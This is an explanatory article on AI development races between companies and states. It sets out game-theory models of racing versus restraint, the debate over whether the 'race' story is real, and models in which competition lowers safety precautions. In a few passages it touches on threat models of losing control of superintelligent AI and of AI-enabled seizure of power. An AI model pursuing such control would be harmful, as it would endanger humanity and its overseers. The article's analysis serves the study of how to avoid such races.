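# Arms races in advanced AI development, and proposals to resolve them by rewarding cooperation or excluding defectors

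## What makes AI development a race

An AI race is a competition among companies or governments to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and to build it sooner. The frontier companies, those with the most capable models at a given time, are mostly American and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba compete with them and with one another. The United States and China also compete as states, and both seek economic growth and military strength from AI. Such a competition is a race in the sense that matters for safety when each party gains by being ahead and can go faster by taking less care.

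Several developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

The competitors want different things. Companies compete for profit, according to the think tank CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, which calls revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan says that the country with the largest AI industry will be able to set global standards and will gain economic and military benefits. Some company heads also have a political goal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both believe a more democratic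 world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

Developing AI carefully takes time, computing power and staff. While a developer tests a new model for dangers before releasing it, a rival can release first. Experiments on keeping models under control use chips that could be training the next model and researchers who could be making it more capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States in 2024 to race, accepted this trade-off. He wanted the country to have a lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, also assume that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier.

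Schedule pressure cut testing short in an older military case, the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values a result, which can include money, security or survival.

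Take two bakeries on the same street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The figures below are weekly profits in hundreds of pounds.

| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays closed** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
| **A opens** | A 12, B 7 | A 8, B 8 |

If A opens alone, it takes customers from B. If both open, the same customers spread their shopping over seven days and both owners pay extra wages. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. A's best reply is to open whether B stays closed (A earns 12 instead of 10) or opens (8 instead of 7). B faces the same payoffs, so both open and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if neither opened. Both opening is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

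Now suppose that each owner values a free Sunday enough to make opening alone worth 9 instead of 12. Each owner then does best to stay closed if her rival does, but still does best to open if her rival opens. Changing this one payoff creates two equilibria, both closed and both open, even though the owners are no kinder than before. Each owner's choice now depends on what she expects the other to do.

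In AI, staying closed corresponds to restraint, which means developing more slowly than one could or with more safety work, and opening corresponds to racing. Much depends on the payoff for coming first, and people who speak of an "AI race" have at least three different prizes in mind.

### Commerce, arms and decisive advantage

In commercial competition, coming first is worth some money for some time, but how much is open to doubt. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that AI products show few network effects, which lock out latecomers by making a service more valuable as more people join it. Customers switch between models on cost and convenience. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The makers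 of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept their leads for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute this to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than an idea in a paper. They also concede that differences in cost, speed or capability might yet produce a lasting advantage in AI. But if they are broadly right, a company that comes second by a few months loses sales but stays in business, so it can exercise restraint and survive.

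An arms race has a narrower meaning. Scharre uses the 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals of comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and as much as 25. Scharre found no arms race in AI by that test. He cited Bloomberg Government's figure of $5 billion for US defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. His figures are old. The Pentagon's own AI budget request, a different and smaller count, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That growth is fast, but the sum is too small to change total military spending much, and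 total spending is what Wallace measured.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The state that comes first has a military advantage until its rival responds, and both may end up worse off. For example, fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop chemical weapons in the First World War. These weapons increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either an important advantage.

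The largest prize is a lead big enough to let its holder impose terms on everyone else, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that the promise of AI that could confer this advantage drives the race. The usual argument is that AI systems good enough to do AI research would build better systems, which would do the research even faster, until a lead of months grew too large for anyone to close. The leader might then be able to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating its submarines and mobile missiles.

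Critics dispute each step of this argument. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lead would compound this way only if self-improvement gave exponential returns. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity also limit progress. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

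Nobody can yet tell by observation whether coming second in AI development would mean lasting subordination or just the loss of a few points of market share, and the players' incentives depend on the answer. A careful player may accept great danger to avoid subordination, but nobody would do so for market share. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, imagine officials tolerating a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

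### Where the competitors stand in 2026

The leading American developers are closely matched. Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, describe laboratories changing places in public rankings of models from month to month. A company that spends a few extra weeks on testing may well lose its place.

China's distance from the frontier is harder to state in one figure. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer one comparison. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson attribute this speed partly to o1's release, which showed competitors that the approach worked. The four-month gap measures how quickly one company reproduced one technique. It doesn't measure China's general lag, let alone how long China would need to overtake a United States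 that had slowed down.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, also narrows the gap. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Unequal funding widens the gap. Zhipu AI has raised a total of around $2 billion, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

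Employees of frontier AI companies have described this pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need the option to buy time. But they say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools for pacing, which means keeping the frontier's advance to a speed that safety work can match. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

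The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now or commit their employers to anything. Still, the statement is hard to dismiss as evidence about incentives, because it comes from the people who would have to slow down, though some of them may find it convenient to present their rivals as the obstacle. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. One reason he gave for signing was that the statement helps to create what game theorists call common knowledge, in which everyone knows that the others see the problem too, and knows that the others know this.

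### What Beijing and Washington say they want

China's official plans are mixed, but they mostly do not describe a sprint to superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that document. The later AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, focuses on spreading AI through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

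Published plans could conceal a secret programme, so actions matter too. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI at scale would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) also points to signs of growing state interest, including a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics and reports that the authorities had warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States.

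American officials speak much more openly of competition. The Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet Washington does not consistently act as if a decisive advantage were at stake. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, when he led AI policy there, defined victory in commercial terms, as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. The government has also repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China, which Rendall and colleagues read as a sign that it has not committed itself to racing.

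### The objection to the word "race"

Some scholars think that calling AI development a race is harmful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that both the story of a race and an actual race are dangerous, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They did not deny that the story had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and states were announcing ambitious goals.

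Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the story of a contest between the United States and China for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West. Many of those who tell this story profit from it, and Transformer gives examples. In a 2017 meeting with American intelligence officials, Altman described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

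These sources are less independent than their number suggests. The Transformer article's author has written on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of their case about China. A speaker's interest in a claim also doesn't make it false. The comparison of what the two governments publish and do is the more solid part of the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that there is a race to AGI, but says it is mainly among American companies.

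Even if he is right about China, a mistaken belief in a race can start one, because players act on the payoffs and rivals they believe they have. In the second version of the bakery game, an owner who wrongly expects her neighbour to open will open herself, and the neighbour's best reply is then to open too. American policy has already followed this pattern in part. Officials in the Biden administration privately told Axios reporters that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first, and that administration introduced the sweeping chip controls of October 2022. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in those years to a worry about China, and how policy came to combine support for American companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow Chinese ones.

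Critics of the race story accept this mechanism, which is why they call the fiction dangerous. A collection of essays from Cambridge, which Computer Weekly describes in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argues that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold. The policy analyst Samm Sacks saw a small instance of this effect at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as Washington released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the gathering that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

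## Which game the racers are playing

Scholars most often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, the two games illustrated by the two versions of the bakery game. Less often, they describe it as a game of chicken. In all three games, two players each choose between restraint and racing. The games differ only in how each player ranks the four outcomes: racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraint while the other races.

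### Three games, three rankings

Suppose that two states, A and B, value the possible results of AI development as follows.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

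Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, turns the game into a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A's best reply to restraint is now restraint (3 instead of 2), but its best reply to racing is still to race. "Stag hunt" is the older name and comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Neither wants to wait for the stag if the other has gone after rabbits.

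Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. The AI example becomes a game of Chicken if the payoff for racing alone returns to 5 and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to −5. Each state then does best to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races.

| Game | Each player's ranking, from best to worst | Best reply |
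|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, restraint against a racer | race, whatever the other does |
| Trust dilemma | mutual restraint, racing alone, mutual racing, restraint against a racer | do the same as the other |
| Chicken | racing alone, mutual restraint, restraint against a racer, mutual racing | do the opposite of the other |

### Adding a chance of disaster

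The first table leaves out the danger that makes people want restraint. Suppose that if one or both states race, a disaster, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, happens with probability p. In a disaster, both states lose 10 instead of receiving the payoffs in the table. If both restrain themselves, there is no risk of disaster.

A lone racer then gets 5 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. Its restrained rival gets 0 if all goes well and −10 if not, so its expected payoff is −10p. If both race, each has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p.

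| Chance of disaster | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Restraint against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 3.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 20 percent | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | −2 |

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only while 5 − 15p is greater than 3, meaning the risk p is below 2/15, or about 13 percent. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 10 percent and in a trust dilemma at 20 percent.

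The best reply to a racer is still to race, however. Against a racer, racing yields 1 − 11p and restraint yields −10p, so racing is better by 1 − p, which is above zero unless disaster is certain. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back faces the same risk and gives up its share of the prize.

The 13 percent threshold is the extra gain from racing alone (5 − 3 = 2) divided by the difference between a lone racer's payoffs for success and disaster (5 + 10 = 15). People who value these outcomes differently get very different thresholds. If success were worth 20 to the lone racer instead of 5, racing alone would stay attractive up to a risk of 57 percent. If the payoff for disaster were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would be about 2 percent.

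Much of the public argument about treaties depends on this ratio. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act, and that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Ash and responds with a model in which both sides get zero if nobody builds superintelligence. In that model, the threshold for restraint reaches 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

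Aschenbrenner's objection, which the post also quotes, is harder to answer. He argues that governments that believed AI was powerful enough to be a serious danger would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, so the prize grows along with the danger. If both double in the running example, so that racing alone is worth 10 and disaster is worth −20, the threshold rises from 13 to 23 percent.

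The safety of restraint also matters. If careful development by both states carried a 5 percent risk of the same disaster, mutual restraint would be worth 2.35 instead of 3, and racing alone would remain attractive up to a risk of almost 18 percent. The argument for restraint therefore depends on how much racing adds to the danger from AI, and a high estimate of the total danger is not enough by itself.

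### When two racers are more dangerous than one

In the examples so far, the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. It could well be higher when both race, for instance because each gives up more safety under pressure from the other. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. If both race, each expects 1 − 3.3, or −2.3, while a state that holds back against a racer expects −2. Restraint is then each state's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

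At lower levels of risk, the same change produces a game of chicken. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent when one side races and 20 percent when both do, racing alone (a payoff of 3.5) still beats mutual restraint (3), but mutual racing (−1.2) is worse than giving way (−1).

A natural assumption is that each racer independently has a chance p of causing the disaster, which makes the combined chance 2p − p². The states then face a prisoner's dilemma if p is below about 9 percent and a game of chicken if it is between 9 and 13 percent. Above 13 percent, restraint is always best. No value of p produces a trust dilemma.

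Whether risks add up in this way depends on what happens after someone wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent its construction, so only the winner's safety matters. In a comment under the post, the teacher grants that if a loser's system could still cause disaster, restraint could be best over a range of probabilities. The disagreement is again about decisive advantage. If the winner gains complete control, a second racer adds less danger, and the trust dilemma is the better description.

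### How large the prize is

The published models differ mostly in what they assume about the prize and the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents the comparison in its simplest form. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of using AGI once it exists.

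If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Accelerating when the rival does not therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, in which the countries rank the outcomes as they would in a trust dilemma.

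For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is one quarter. A country that accelerates alone then gains a quarter of the difference, or 20. With a shared cost of 10 the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and with a shared cost of 30 they face a trust dilemma. Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues don't say which dilemma the United States and China face, because they don't estimate any of these quantities.

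In their model, too, the best reply to a rival who accelerates is always to accelerate, because one accelerating racer is enough to bring the whole cost c. They dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but this result depends partly on the cost being fixed. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Players who meet repeatedly, with no known last round, can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate against a defector. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat is strong only while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development has the higher payoff in the meantime. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer.

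### Whether states want to win or to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that the case for racing fails even if two of its premises are true. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to develop it. The second is that states are rational and well informed and put their own survival first.

They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if these premises were true. A rival that understood the stakes might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A system able to overcome a superpower's military would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer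 mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

A "non-negligible" probability of these outcomes is not generally enough for this argument, though they write that it is. At a 5 percent risk of disaster in the running example, both states much prefer mutual restraint (3) to mutual racing (0.45), but each would do even better by racing alone (4.25), so they are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

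The premise that states want only to survive supplies the missing step. Such a state gains hardly more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, because a rival that has not entered the race does not threaten it. A small risk is therefore enough to make restraint the better choice. A state that wants dominance for its own sake would prefer restraint only if the risk were much larger. Katzke and Futerman assume the survival premise without defending it, and it fits poorly with the American Action Plan's talk of global dominance.

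In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but by a different argument. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may fail to gain a decisive advantage. One reason they give for this possible failure is that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a rival could catch up. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

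The last change decides the result. Before it, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and racing is still the better reply to a racer, so a state never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. The benefits that change the result include joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse, which rivals get only by actively working together, not by merely slowing down. So the argument is better evidence that two states could create a trust dilemma than that they are already in one. It would be stronger if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also counted the risk of catastrophe when only one state races, since a lone racer could cause one too.

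### When one racer is ahead

All the models so far treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one side to be ahead. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it is not fully independent of the other papers. Dung is one of its authors, and two more belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

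Each state in their model either races or pauses, and four variables determine which is better:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

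The winning state has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The word "pause" is a little misleading, because one of the two states still wins when both pause. The paper presents it as a moratorium, but in the mathematics it means slow and perfectly safe development.

Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds" with different stable outcomes. In Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

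Their formulas give the boundaries between these worlds. When two equally capable states compete in a winner-take-all race, under the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that the paper illustrates, they are in Preemption until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They are then in Trust until it is about 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when it is less clear what it takes to win.

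Safe Harmony is possible because a pausing state sometimes wins even against a racer, in which case no catastrophe follows. With equal states and low uncertainty, the risk of catastrophe is about 12 percent if one state races and the full 15 percent if both do. Because the difference is small, the catastrophe must be very bad to outweigh the fear of losing.

Subversion appears when one racer is far ahead. If the frontrunner has a 95 percent chance of winning when both sides take equal care, it does best to pause, however small the cost of a catastrophe. The laggard keeps racing until a catastrophe is almost four times as bad as a safe win is good. Models with equal players leave out the possibility that the side behind has the most to gain from cutting corners.

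The 15 percent figure is weaker than the rest. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Fifteen percent lies among these numbers, but none of them measures how much risk a race would add compared with careful development.

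### Beliefs about the risk

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that perceptions are shifting in favour of restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration on frontier AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards.

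Their evidence about governments stops in 2024, and later evidence is less encouraging. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals, and that in early 2025 it moved to dismiss most of the federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chinese President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but this is weak evidence of how he would weigh that risk against falling behind.

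Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This need not lead to a race, because a leader who doubts superintelligence is possible should discount the prize as well as the danger. A leader who believes in the prize but not the danger is more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is closer to this second view.

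A state that races can also drive its rival to race, as critics of the race story warn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing may lead the rival to conclude wrongly that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes a rival's beliefs than that it changes the real payoffs. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

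### Different beliefs, different games

If the two sides disagree about the risk, they are playing different games. Suppose that in the running example A puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. A then values racing alone at only 1.25 and will hold back if B does, but B values it at 4.25 and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race too, despite the risk it sees, because it expects −1.75 from mutual racing and −2.5 from holding back alone.

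The same thing happens if both states accept the 25 percent figure but A wrongly thinks that B does not, so common knowledge matters in practice. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk identically, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model. They expect countries to have an incentive to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger.

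With more than two players, the least worried player may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these programmes are far from the frontier, so the problem is smaller than the count suggests, but the same reasoning applies to the few companies at the frontier.

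### Who does the choosing

All these models treat a state as a single person with a single set of payoffs, but a state's decision results from many smaller contests inside it. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American party in power, which has to win a presidential election every four years and may choose a policy for its short-term effect even if that policy harms the country later.

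Companies also have their own payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of their companies, but companies also influence governments. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying for a race with past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. A government that relies on such groups for information about its rival may wrongly think it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

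A country's interests can differ greatly from those of its decision-makers. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, a concentration of power, would be a disaster for American democracy but could benefit the people who ended up holding that power. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a more personal motive. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see fast development as the difference between dying and living almost forever. That person would put a far higher value on success than the 5 in the running example, and might accept a risk of disaster that most citizens would refuse.

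### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

In a trust dilemma, each side may be willing to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let r be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. In the running example, with a 20 percent risk of disaster, restraint is worth 3r − 2(1 − r) to A and racing is worth 2r − 1.2(1 − r), so restraint is better if r is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. The threshold rises to 77 percent if the risk of disaster is 15 percent, and falls to 22 percent if the risk is 30 percent.

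Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect to argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because the more dangerous a race is, the less confidence each side needs in the other. Verification lets each side see that the other is keeping its promise, but it doesn't change the payoffs. Since neither side wants to race alone, Katzke and Futerman think that with this assurance, enforcement would probably be unnecessary.

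But the confidence required also depends on how badly a state fares if it holds back and its rival races. The running example sets this payoff at 0, before counting the risk of disaster. If falling behind were as bad as the disaster itself, at −10, with nothing else changed, A would have to be 90 percent sure that B would hold back, instead of 44 percent. The states would still be in a trust dilemma, but they would need very good inspections to escape it. Katzke and Futerman grant a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, but this assumption counts against their claim that imperfect verification would be enough.

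In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It would go ahead if it thought Chinese domination was as bad as losing control.

Additional rivals also make assurance harder. If A has one rival and is 80 percent sure that it will hold back, that is well above the 44 percent A needs. With four such rivals choosing independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41 percent, which is too low if a single racer is enough to leave A behind.

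In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance alone does not stop a race. A state would race even if inspectors could prove that its rival had stopped, because it most prefers to race alone. The reward for restraint or the penalty for racing has to be large enough to make the state prefer restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this enforcement, to distinguish it from verification, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They add that few concrete enforcement proposals would be likely to move the major powers.

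In a game of chicken, assurance can even do harm, because a state that proves it will hold back gives its rival a reason to race. Each side would rather be the first to commit visibly to racing and force the other to give way. If both do this, they get the outcome both like least.

Nobody knows the real values of p or the payoffs well enough to say which side of the threshold the United States and China are on, and the two countries may be on different sides. This uncertainty favours agreements that include some enforcement, because a penalty large enough to solve a prisoner's dilemma also works in a trust dilemma, while inspections alone work only in a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the states can reach a trust dilemma, but they still want both verification and enforcement in case they have underestimated the temptation to race.

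## How competition lowers safety

The prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma and chicken give each player only two choices, restraint or racing. A real developer can also choose something in between, giving up some speed for more safety. Formal models of this tradeoff show how much safety developers give up when they compete, and why.

### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

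A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities, and that A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its best way to win is to stay just under that level, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets A win, it expects (1 − e)s. B therefore has no reason to overtake A as long as

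(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

In equilibrium, A's safety level is the highest this condition allows, which is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To overtake A, B would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let A win. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win with a level of almost 0.4. B would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from letting A win, so A would lose the race.

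In this example, A wins whether or not B competes, but competition makes A win less safely. If A could count on B not to compete, A would choose full safety and get 1, and B would get 0.5. In the race, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2.

Close competition is dangerous in this model because the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. Halving the lead to 0.1 halves A's safety, while a lead of 0.5 would make A completely safe. Doubling enmity to 1 also halves A's safety. These numbers are hard to apply to real companies, because the model measures a lead against the advantage a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions. The leading American developers change places within months, which suggests that their leads are small. But nobody has measured how much time they would gain by dropping all safety work, and if it were only a few days, even a small lead would be enough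 to protect safety.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows who will lead. They let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with equal probability. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
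|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, µ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, µ = 2, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **5 teams, µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5** | 80% | 86% | 83% |

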